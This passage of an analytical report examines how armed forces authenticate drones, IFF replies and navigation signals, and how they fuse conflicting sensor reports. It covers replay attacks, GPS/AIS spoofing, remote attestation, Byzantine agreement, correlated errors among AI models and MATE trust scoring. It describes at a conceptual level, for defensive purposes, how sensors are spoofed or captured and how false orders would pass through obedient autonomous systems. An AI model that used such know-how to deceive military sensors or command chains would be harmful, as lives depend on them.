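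4. The ship's computer uses the public key to check that the signature fits the report. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails.
5. The ship's computer compares the time in the report with its own clock and rejects a report that is too old.

Without the last step, an opponent could record a genuine "clear sea" report and resend it an hour later, when a missile is in the air, and the signature would still be valid.

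A one-time number, or nonce, can replace the timestamp. The ship sends the drone an unpredictable number, and the drone includes it in its signed reply, which shows that the reply was signed after the ship sent the number. This requires an extra radio exchange but no clock. Timestamps need trustworthy clocks at both ends, and many devices set theirs by satellite navigation, which an opponent may be falsifying.

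Devices can also share a single secret key. The codes are then shorter and quicker to compute, but any device with the key can forge messages from the others, so an enemy who captures one device can impersonate any device in the group.

Ordinary digital signatures can be too slow for small machines. US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity at least once a second, but *TBRD* (2025) reports that each signature took 1.2 seconds to compute on the mobile hardware tested. A drone that slow could not sign every message. The paper describes a faster scheme, in which the drone attaches a short code made with a secret key and reveals the key a moment later. Receivers must store the message and cannot trust it until the key arrives, by which time it is too late to use the key for a forgery. Signing this way took 10 milliseconds, and the authentication overhead was half that of ordinary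 signatures.

### A valid reply and a silent aircraft

Armed forces use authentication most visibly in identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or aircraft sends an encrypted challenge, and a friendly transponder computes the right reply with the current key. Western forces adopted Mode 5 to replace an older version of IFF. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes Mode 5 as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder, and it cannot identify any others.

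A valid reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose 900 friendly military aircraft, 90 airliners and 10 attackers approach a ship over some weeks. If 2 per cent of the friendly military transponders fail, 18 friendly aircraft will not answer the encrypted challenge, and neither will any of the airliners or attackers. Only 10 of these 118 silent aircraft, about 8 per cent, are hostile. Even if no transponders failed, the share would rise only to 10 per cent. The crew can rule out the airliners by sending the civil query, which civil transponders answer, but the civil reply is not encrypted, so an attacker can imitate it.

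Friendly pilots sometimes switch their transponders off to avoid giving away their position. Mode 5 therefore sends a final query before a force fires, and a transponder should answer it even on standby. This query does not help if the transponder is broken, as the British Tornado's probably was when a Patriot battery shot it down in 2003. Yet the ground crew had checked the transponder and found it working, and the aircrew had noted that the switches were set correctly, according to the board of inquiry's report as quoted by Armada International (2017).

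An IFF specialist told Breaking Defense (2020) that a pilot needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before engaging. The rule is sound, but the Patriot crew could have believed they had met it. The Tornado had sent no IFF reply and the computer had classified it as a missile, and these two signs were misleading for unrelated reasons.

Compatibility is a further difficulty. In a two-week exercise off the US East Coast in 2013, American and allied aircraft with Mode 5 equipment from several makers flew 272 sorties. Many types of equipment worked together, but Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system both needed to improve their use of the final query. The Aegis ship could not join in at first because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications over Link 16 because they used different versions of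 the message standard. Eleven years later, investigators listed missing Mode 5 displays among the faults on the cruiser Gettysburg, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

Forces still shoot down friendly aircraft. On 1 March 2026, Washington time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). Press reports attributed the shots to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. It is unclear whether the F-15s' IFF transponders were on. A former US fighter pilot quoted in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* said that a silent transponder would not have justified firing.

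On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The military has not said what part IFF played. Neither case is yet evidence that the cryptography failed, and the known faults in earlier shootdowns were in the equipment around it.

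### Position broadcasts that anyone can imitate

Crews in a crisis also rely on civil broadcasts that traditionally carry no authentication. Ships above 300 gross tons and all passenger ships must broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Most airliners broadcast similar information through a system called ADS-B. Its messages travel in plain text with no built-in way to detect tampering, according to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025). An attacker can invent an aircraft or change the reported position of a real one.

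Adding signatures to ADS-B messages is hard because each message has room for only 56 bits of data. A standard 512-bit signature would fill ten more messages. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) reviews proposals for shorter signatures and for a protocol that fits authentication into the existing bandwidth. These proposals would help only once aircraft and receivers worldwide had adopted them.

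Even a signed AIS message could give a false position, because the transponder broadcasts whatever position the ship's satellite-navigation receiver computes. Civil GPS signals are weak and unauthenticated, so an attacker on the ground can jam them or replace them with stronger counterfeits (spoofing). Every ship in the area may then broadcast a false position, even though its equipment is working properly.

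Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured how often this happens. They searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 for positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than five kilometres from a ship's predicted path. A single ship with such errors might have a faulty transponder or a crew hiding its location, so the researchers looked for places where many ships, typically from dozens of countries, showed the same errors at the same time.

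They found 31 such zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. In the eastern Mediterranean, several appeared to jump to a spot near an airport in Jordan, perhaps as a side effect of defences against drones. Independent reports of spoofing exist for only 13 of the 31 zones. But the method probably undercounts, because it misses shifts of less than five kilometres and episodes shorter than half an hour. It also cannot identify who was transmitting.

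One zone lay in the Red Sea off Sudan. In May 2025, months after the period studied, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there when its displayed position jumped far from its true one, and it was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues had found the same pattern there in January. They also detected persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran.

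That war made the problem worse. MundoMaritimo reports that interference in the Gulf affected more than 1,650 merchant ships, though its article relies largely on the head of a company that sells navigation technology. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, counted two groundings and one collision from satellite-navigation interference in 2025, which together cost nearly $100 million. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026), he also mentions speculation that Iran used spoofing to make crews believe their ships were still outside its waters. He offers no proof, but a false position like this could start a crisis, because the crew would sincerely deny an intrusion that the coastguard could see on radar.

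Europe's satellite-navigation system, Galileo, now authenticates some of its civil signals through a service called OSNMA. The service became operational on 24 July 2025 and was the first to offer open authentication from a global navigation system, according to the European Commission (2025). Like the drone scheme, OSNMA uses delayed keys. The satellites reveal each key about 30 seconds after sending the codes made with it, so a receiver could use false data for about half a minute before the check fails.

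OSNMA proves that the navigation data came from Galileo, but a receiver works out its position from when the signals arrive. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them ten microseconds late, the data still pass the check but the satellite seems three kilometres farther away than it is. A second service, still in qualification in 2026, is meant to authenticate the distance measurement too (EUSPA's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*). EUSPA, the EU's space agency, also plans to supply authentication for GPS navigation data.

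Neither service can stop jamming. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits OSNMA to purposes that do not affect human safety unless it is used with certified additional systems. Armed forces have their own encrypted satellite signals, but nearby merchant ships and airliners generally do not, and a warship's crew also has to interpret broadcasts from those ships and aircraft.

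### Checking a device's software

An opponent who has broken into a drone's computer need not forge its signature, because the altered software can sign false reports with the genuine key. Attestation addresses this. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The document is informational and does not prescribe a particular protocol. Applied to the drone, the procedure would run as follows:

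1. When the drone starts, a small program in read-only memory computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the operating system.
2. A verifier, which might be a computer on the ship, sends the drone a fresh nonce.
3. A protected part of the drone's hardware signs the hashes together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved values, usually from the manufacturer.
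5. The ship's combat system receives the verdict and applies its own rules. It might use the drone's reports fully, show them with a warning or ignore them.

An altered program cannot conceal itself, because in the first step another program records its hash before it runs. But nothing measures the read-only program at the start of the chain, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's word for it.

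A fresh nonce proves that the signature is new, but the hashes may date from when the drone started, hours earlier. An attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software while it runs may leave the hashes unchanged. The drone's state can also change immediately after the check, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge.

In a group of devices, a lead device can collect evidence from the others and pass it on, as the main unit of a large internet router does for its other parts. This matters when a ship has to check many devices quickly, such as a hypothetical swarm of 100 drones. If the ship checks them one by one and each exchange takes 0.2 seconds, the last result arrives after 20 seconds, half of the captain's 40 seconds. If each drone sends a kilobyte of evidence over a link that carries 50 kilobits a second, transmission alone takes 16 seconds.

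The drones could instead form a tree, with each one checking two below it and passing up a short summary. A hundred drones fit into seven levels. If the branches can work at the same time, the check takes about 2.6 seconds, and the ship receives one brief message. But a compromised drone near the top could falsely report that every drone beneath it had passed.

The ship can also save time by broadcasting a new number to the whole swarm every few seconds. The drones include this number in their evidence, so none needs its own nonce. An attacker who delays these broadcasts can make old evidence look fresh, and Birkholz and colleagues note that detecting lost or reordered messages does not prevent this.

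### When both checks pass and the report is false

Suppose the captain asks whether there is a missile after spoofing has shifted the drone's computed position by four kilometres. The drone's autopilot has corrected for an error that did not exist, so the camera is pointing at the wrong stretch of sea.

The drone reports a clear sea at the requested coordinates. Its signature is valid, the nonce is the one the ship sent, the report is half a second old, and the attestation hashes match the approved values. The picture does show an empty sea, but the area it shows is four kilometres from where the captain thinks it is, so the missile is outside the frame.

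The drone can also send a false report when its position is correct. If it uses a neural network to find missiles, the network may mistake this missile for a seabird. Attestation would still succeed, because the drone is running the approved network. In both cases the captain may trust the false report more because it has passed two checks.

| Tool | Sender | Integrity | Software | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
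| Ordinary AIS or ADS-B | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Signature with time or nonce | Holder of the key | Unaltered and recent | Not proved | Not proved |
| Valid IFF reply | Holder of a current friendly key | Fresh reply | Not proved | Intentions not proved |
| Galileo OSNMA | Galileo | Navigation data unaltered | Not applicable | Position not proved |
| Attestation | Device with a recognised key | Evidence unaltered | Matched approved values when measured | Not proved |

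Only other evidence, such as a reading from a different sensor or the device's past record, can fill the last column. The cryptography is still useful because it forces an opponent to deceive or capture a real device instead of simply transmitting a forgery.

### Captured, cut-off and outdated devices

A captured drone still has its keys, so if the captor leaves its software unchanged and points its camera at a staged scene, the drone will pass checks of both its keys and its software. Secure chips make keys harder to copy, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. They recommend limiting trust, where necessary, to devices that the owner controls. A manufacturer's certificate proves only that a drone is a genuine example of its model, and the opponent may have bought the same model.

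Once a force knows that a device has been captured, it can revoke the device's key by telling every receiver to reject it, but jamming can block that message. A ship that has been cut off must then either accept keys that may have been revoked or reject its own drones.

Keys that expire quickly make a force less dependent on revocation, and TBRD limits each set of keys to one mission. If keys last 24 hours and a capture is equally likely at any time, the captor can use a key for 12 hours on average. One-hour keys reduce that to 30 minutes, but after three hours of jamming, the ship can no longer authenticate any drone whose keys it could not renew. Loading a week's keys in advance solves this, but a captor may then obtain all of them.

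Coalitions have to distribute keys across national systems, and this can fail even between close allies. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one set of codes. Attestation is more sensitive than key distribution because a partner's evidence may reveal that its drones run an old program with a known weakness. The partner could run the verifier itself and share only the verdict, but its allies would then have to trust that verifier. Coalitions also need a common format for approved values, and the IETF's was still a draft in March 2026.

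Older equipment may lack the hardware for attestation or room in its messages for signatures. A force that rejects such equipment loses useful sensors, but if it makes a general exception, an opponent can present a forgery as an old device. Under a narrower exception, the force would display unsigned reports but never allow one to trigger a weapon by itself.

### Authenticated orders

Machines that can fire also need to check that their orders are genuine. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that this matters more as autonomous systems replace soldiers, who can question an order that makes no sense or refuse one that is plainly illegal. If obedient machines fill every level below the commander, a false order from the top reaches the whole force without resistance. This replacement has begun on a small scale, with crewed aircraft that direct several autonomous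 drones.

Torges draws three safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Cryptographic authentication should ensure that machines act only on genuine orders. Containment should limit how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach. If ten separate keys each control 100 drones, someone who steals one key gains control of a tenth of the force, unless a shared flaw exposes all ten. The third safeguard is a check on the order itself, such as requiring two people to approve it. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two safeguards, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which restricts it.

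The argument's distinction between a genuine order and a sound one already applies, although the argument concerns forces that do not yet exist and its most extreme case has a single human at the top. If a person did send the "inadvertent command" that started a drone boat's engine while the boat was under tow in California, even perfect authentication would have accepted it. An officer planning a coup would also hold valid keys, and obedient machines would carry out that officer's orders more reliably than soldiers might.

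A two-person rule suits an order to attack a port better than missile defence, where the captain has forty seconds to act. Stop orders are harder to secure. If drones accept them with weak authentication, an opponent can halt the drones by forging one. If drones require the full procedure, jamming or an expired key may prevent their own commander from recalling them.

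## How many independent sensors does it take to outvote a wrong one?

Authentication and attestation cannot establish whether there is a missile, so the captain in the strait has to compare reports from different sensors. The value of a second report depends mainly on whether both sensors could be wrong for the same reason.

### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose again that an attack is under way in one period out of 1,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the quiet periods. Under Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real equals the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. In 100,000 periods there are 100 attacks and 99,900 quiet periods, which gives these counts:

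| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% of 100 = 99 | 1% of 99,900 = 999 | 99 ÷ 1,098 = 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 99% of 99 = 98 | 1% of 999 = 10 | 98 ÷ 108 = 91% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 98 | 0.5% of 99,900 = 500 | 98 ÷ 598 = 16% |

The last row assumes that a shared fault makes both sensors give a false alarm together in 0.5 per cent of quiet periods. Each sensor still has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so engineers who tested them separately would find nothing unusual. But the second alarm now only doubles the odds of an attack, whereas an alarm from an independent sensor would multiply them by 99.

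A common-cause failure is a single fault that makes several devices wrong at once, such as a software error, a power-supply fault or a false satellite-navigation signal. Adding more sensors of the same kind does not help if the shared fault sets off all of them, because the 500 false alarms remain and the chance of an attack cannot rise above about 17 per cent. Adding one independent sensor to the faulty pair would raise that chance to 95 per cent if all three gave an alarm.

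The same arithmetic applies when sensors disagree, as the captain's radar and camera do. If the camera is independent and as good as the radar, its negative reading exactly cancels the radar's alarm, and the chance of a missile returns to one in 1,000. If the camera would show only half of all missiles, the chance is about 5 per cent. With that weaker camera, the chance rises to 85 per cent in a crisis where a missile is present in one period out of ten.

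A force must also decide how many alarms to require before it acts. If it waits for two independent sensors to agree, it almost eliminates false alarms but misses 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. If it has three independent sensors and acts when any two agree, both error rates are about 0.03 per cent. But if two of the three share the fault described above, false alarms become about 17 times as frequent.

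### Two kinds of sensor for nuclear warning

The United States requires two sources that detect different physical effects to confirm incoming missiles before it launches a retaliatory strike, a rule known as "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars later detect the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds may cause a false infrared detection, but it does not produce a radar echo.

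The first missile-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive. Infrared satellites followed about a decade later, in the early 1970s. One reason for wanting them, according to The Space Review, was that a Soviet weapon travelling part of the way around the Earth in orbit could have approached over the South Pole, where there was no radar coverage. Having both kinds of sensor helped during the false alarm of 1979, but in 1983 radar could not help Petrov in time.

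Waiting for the second sensor takes time. Under a policy adopted in 1979, US land-based missiles had to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning, according to War on the Rocks. The launch sequence took five minutes, so detection, assessment, communication and the president's decision had to fit into the other 25.

Commanders in a regional war have even less time, and they accept a lower standard of proof. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a partly redacted US instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction required nearly error-free warning of a strategic attack. For short-range missiles, it put speed first and accepted more false reports, a policy called "assured" warning. In peacetime an operator had to take two actions to release such a report, but a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis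 or war. The captain in the strait could therefore receive warnings that had passed fewer checks at a time when false ones were most dangerous.

Hayes also points out that both warning systems used the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault there could affect both. In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted a new ground program for processing missile-warning data, and its supplier said it uses machine learning "throughout the stack" (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). Satellites that send data through one program are not fully independent, though a separate radar could still contradict them.

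A common cause can also stop every warning at once. On the night of 12 October 2026 Russia fired ballistic missiles at Kyiv, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had received no advance warning from its partners. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) reported that the cause was unclear at first and that there were allegations Washington had threatened to restrict intelligence. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio later blamed a software error, according to Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*. The article also says that Ukraine and the United States' European allies all depend on the same American-supplied warnings, and that Europe would need at least ten years to build its own satellite network. Whatever the cause, a dozen governments that all relied on that source would have learned nothing by checking with one another.

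Sensor fusion can weaken the two-sensor rule even when both sensors work. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* explains that China has built the satellites and radars needed for such a rule. But the Chinese military wants to react faster and is trying to fuse data from different sensors, which could undermine separate confirmation. Assessing a secret system from outside, Jamestown Foundation judges that China probably has no such safeguard and expects AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones.

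Suppose fusion software responds to a satellite alarm by lowering the radar's detection threshold in the same area. The radar's false-alarm rate there might rise from 1 to 10 per cent. With the earlier figures, two alarms would make an attack about 50 per cent likely instead of 91 per cent, because the first alarm has made the second easier to trigger. The commander could avoid this by seeing what the radar detected before the software adjusted the threshold.

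Current satellites also cannot easily detect or track some hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre, according to US auditors quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*. The Pentagon plans to put at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track them. Hundreds of satellites would be harder for an enemy to destroy than a handful, but an error in shared software could still affect them all.

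Two sensors can also both correctly detect a launch that is no threat, such as the Soviet training launches of March 1980. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to help with detection, for example by comparing a launch's heat with that of known missiles or by spotting a failing sensor. She argues that deciding whether a launch is an attack takes political and military context that AI may lack.

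### When a faulty device tells each receiver something different

So far each sensor has sent everyone the same report, even when it was wrong. In a Byzantine fault, a component may behave in any way, including sending "missile" to one ship and "no missile" to another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many devices a network needs to cope with such faults. It models the problem as generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. The US Army's missile-defence command was among the sponsors.

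Agreement on a sensor's report has two requirements. All working receivers must use the same report, and if the sender is working, it must be the report that was sent. Three devices cannot guarantee this if one may be faulty and messages carry no signatures. Suppose a radar sends its report to computers A and B. A receives "missile", but B reports to A that the radar sent "no missile". A cannot determine whether B is faulty or the radar sent two different reports, because it receives the same messages in both cases. To be safe against a faulty B, A must use the report it received directly from the radar. B must do the same to be safe against a faulty A, so a faulty radar can make the two computers act on opposite reports.

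A third computer, C, solves the problem. Each computer tells the other two what it received from the radar, then takes the majority of its three values. If C is faulty, A still has "missile" from the radar and from B. If the radar is faulty, all three computers are working, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same result.

In general, at least 3m + 1 devices are needed to withstand m faulty ones, so one fault takes four devices, two take seven and three take ten. The number of messages also grows quickly. With ten devices and three possible faults, the method needs four rounds and can require about 3,000 messages.

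Signatures remove the two-thirds requirement. If the radar must sign its reports, A can forward the signed "missile" report to B, and B cannot alter it undetected. If the radar has signed two contradictory reports, both computers can detect that it is faulty and apply a rule agreed in advance. Three devices can then withstand one fault, and working devices in larger networks can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty.

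The proof assumes that messages between working devices arrive and that a receiver can tell when one is missing, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. Jamming undermines both assumptions. If messages are unsigned, a jammed link counts as another faulty device, but with signed messages the method still works as long as some route remains open between the working devices.

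Agreement would help with the interaction problem, because allied ships that act on different pictures can surprise one another, but it would not tell them which picture is right. Lamport and colleagues wrote that their method guarantees only that every computer uses the same input, and that a missile-defence system also needs several radars. If a radar sends every computer the same false track, they will all agree on it.

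### Finding the overlap between readings

For measurements such as distance, a computer can use the fact that accurate readings must overlap. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals.

Suppose five sensors report a missile's distance in kilometres as [10, 14], [11, 15], [12, 16], [13, 17] and [30, 34]. No distance lies in all five, so at least one sensor must be wrong. If the engineers allow for one fault, the computer looks for distances that lie in at least four intervals:

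- Between 12 and 13 kilometres, three intervals overlap.
- Between 13 and 14 kilometres, four overlap.
- Between 14 and 15 kilometres, three overlap.

The result is [13, 14]. The last sensor's interval does not overlap it, so the computer can mark that sensor as faulty. A plain average of the five midpoints would have given 17.2 kilometres, which is above the upper limit of all four other intervals.

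The answer can be wrong if more sensors are faulty than the computer allows for. Suppose the missile is really 12.5 kilometres away, so the sensor reporting [13, 17] is wrong too. A computer that allows for one fault still returns [13, 14], which excludes the true distance. If it allows for two, it returns [12, 15], which is less precise but includes the true distance.

Marzullo showed that if engineers know how wide a valid interval can be, the method needs a majority of working sensors to keep its result usefully narrow, so three sensors can tolerate one fault. If a faulty sensor can report an interval of any width without being detected, more than two-thirds must work, so tolerating one fault takes four sensors. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that the method performed well in simulations with ten sensors as long as no more than a third were faulty.

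The readings must also refer to the same moment. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, so the computer has to widen a ten-second-old reading by up to three kilometres on each side. After half a minute the interval may be too wide to exclude anything.

### When an enemy chooses which sensors fail

Researchers in secure state estimation study when a computer can work out an object's position and movement even though an attacker controls some of the sensors. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), when the sensors have no random error, the computer can get the right answer despite any attack on k of them if and only if it could still work out the answer after losing any 2k of them.

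The number is 2k because the computer doesn't know which k sensors are false. Suppose two of four sensors report a missile to the north and the other two report it to the south. An attacker who controls either pair could have produced these readings. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) concludes more generally that recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half the sensors or more. This threshold allows more false sensors than the Byzantine one because the theory assumes a single, trustworthy aggregator, so the receivers do not have to agree among themselves.

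Even a large majority of accurate sensors may not be enough to outvote a wrong one. Suppose a stationary ship has five sensors, three that measure only direction and two that measure distance. If an attacker alters one distance sensor, the other four are still accurate, but the ship has two conflicting distances and can't tell which is right, because the other three sensors don't measure distance.

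Real sensors also have random error, and an attacker can hide a false reading within it. If the fifth sensor in the interval example had reported [14, 18] instead of [30, 34], the result would have widened to [13, 15], and the computer would not have marked that sensor as faulty. When sensors are noisy, engineers can try to limit the damage from a hidden attack but cannot expect an exact answer.

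Sensors on a battlefield also cover different areas. A radar behind a headland cannot detect a missile on the other side, so its failure to report one should not count as a vote against the missile being there. Of ten sensors around the strait, perhaps only two could have seen a particular stretch of water, and that number can change every minute as ships and drones move.

The theorems allow for an enemy that chooses which sensors to corrupt, but only up to a fixed number, and planners cannot learn that number from peacetime failure rates. If five sensors each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, three or more will fail together less than 1 per cent of the time, but an enemy that can corrupt three can choose when to do it. If all five depend on civil GPS to locate what they see, one false signal may shift all their reported positions in the same way.

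A force can try to expose a hidden attack by making its own machine do something unpredictable. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a method that adds small changes to a drone's control commands. Accurate sensors should register the resulting movements, while false data may not match them. In drone simulations, the method exposed attacks on satellite navigation and laser ranging. But it requires some sensors that the operator already knows are secure, and those may be hard to identify in a crisis.

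### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them to interpret the same data may not give armed forces independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

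Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated the effective number of independent judges in a group of models whose errors overlap. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0 means the models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 when they judged which of two replies was better, so the three were worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than two. The effective number measures how much independent information the models provide, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

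Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but no voting method could have chosen the right answer to any of them.

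On some tasks, a majority vote among models is less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs written by 12 models improved results by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

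Voting can still reduce failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It advises developers to measure how often models fail together, since different company names are weak evidence that models fail independently, and to repeat the measurement after every update.

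Forecasting is closer to the work of an intelligence analyst. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions about future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The comparison probably overstates the models' shared bias, because Spiro counted the gap between a forecast and what happened as error. Even two perfect forecasters would appear to err together whenever something unlikely occurred.

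None of these experiments used radar data or pictures of missiles, so they cannot show how often military models would fail together. The case is simpler when several devices run one model. If the network in the captain's drone mistakes a missile for a seabird, a second drone with the same network and a similar view will probably make the same mistake. The captain can estimate how many independent sources there are by asking what the reports have in common:

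| Reports that agree | What they share | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| The same track on two allied ships | The first ship's radar | One |
| Ten drones with one recognition network | The network, and perhaps the view | Close to one if the network is wrong |
| Fifty ships' satellite-navigation positions | The satellite signals | One during spoofing |
| An infrared satellite and a radar, fused by one program | The program | Two against sunlight on clouds, one against a software error |
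| Three analysts using one database | The database | One if an entry is out of date |

The last row describes what may have gone wrong in Minab, where another analyst or AI model using the same outdated record would have repeated the error.

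## Can each device be given a running trust score?

A majority vote gives every sensor the same weight, even though a force that has used its devices for weeks knows that some have been right more often than others. Researchers have tried to turn this record into a trust score for each device, a number from 0 to 1 that software updates with every report. Such a score might expose a captured drone whose keys are still valid. It might also help the captain in the strait choose between a radar and a camera that disagree, if a device's past behaviour reliably predicts how it will behave when a missile is in the air.

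### How MATE updates a score

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) describe one of the most complete methods in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*. They designed MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, for "smart cities" in which self-driving cars and roadside sensors share what they detect. The research offices of the US Navy and Air Force helped pay for the work. An aggregator keeps one score for each device and another for each track.

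Each score comes from a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Confirmations raise α, contradictions raise β, and the score is the mean:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

A new device might start at Beta(1, 1), which treats every level of trustworthiness as equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(800, 200) both have a mean of 0.8, but the second represents far more evidence, so a new report barely changes that mean.

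Suppose the captain's drone has reached Beta(8, 2) and the ship's computer runs MATE. Each round has five steps:

1. **Drift.** Old evidence loses some of its weight. In one version, the new α is (1 − ω) × old α + ω × starting α, and β changes in the same way. With ω = 0.1 and a start at Beta(1, 1), the drone moves to Beta(7.3, 1.9). Its score is still 0.79, but it now rests on less evidence.
2. **Field of view.** The computer works out what the drone should be able to see. MATE does this with lidar, a laser scanner. The farthest reflection in each direction marks the edge of the visible area, so a device loses no trust for missing an object behind a building.
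3. **Track scores.** If a device reports a track, the track's α rises by the device's trust. If the device should have seen the object but did not report it, the track's β rises by the same amount.
4. **Value and confidence.** The computer then judges the device against the tracks. If the device reports a track, the value v is the track's trust. If it misses a track it should have seen, v is 1 minus the track's trust. The confidence c is 1 minus the variance of the track's distribution, so a well-established track counts for more.
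5. **Device score.** The new α is α + c × v, and the new β is β + c × (1 − v).

If the drone misses a track with a trust of 0.9, v is 0.1 and c is close to 1. The drone's distribution becomes about Beta(7.4, 2.8), and its score falls to 0.73. Hallyburton and Pajic think trust should fall faster than it rises, so MATE can multiply the increase in β whenever v is low. With a multiplier of nine, the distribution would become Beta(7.4, 10.0) and the score would fall to 0.43.

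The aggregator uses these scores when it combines readings. Suppose it places a ship 10 kilometres away, the drone reports 11, and the usual rule would move the estimate halfway, to 10.5. MATE multiplies that movement by the drone's trust score of 0.43, so the estimate moves only to about 10.2. The aggregator also flags tracks with low trust but keeps them in memory so it can still use them to update the devices' scores.

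The chance that the drone's next missile alarm is real depends partly on the base rate of missile attacks and on how often the drone gives false alarms. MATE's score includes neither, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being real.

### Results on simulated roads

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator, at busy junctions where buildings and traffic blocked part of each device's view. They tuned MATE's settings on hundreds of simulated attacks, then examined three cases with four devices each.

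In one case, a compromised device reported objects that did not exist, and MATE removed 94 per cent of the tracking error the attack caused. This error measure combines position errors with penalties for missing or invented objects. When two of the four devices reported false moving objects, the average reduction was 76 per cent. In the third case, a device concealed two real objects. The shared picture barely changed because other devices could see them, but the compromised device's trust score still fell quickly.

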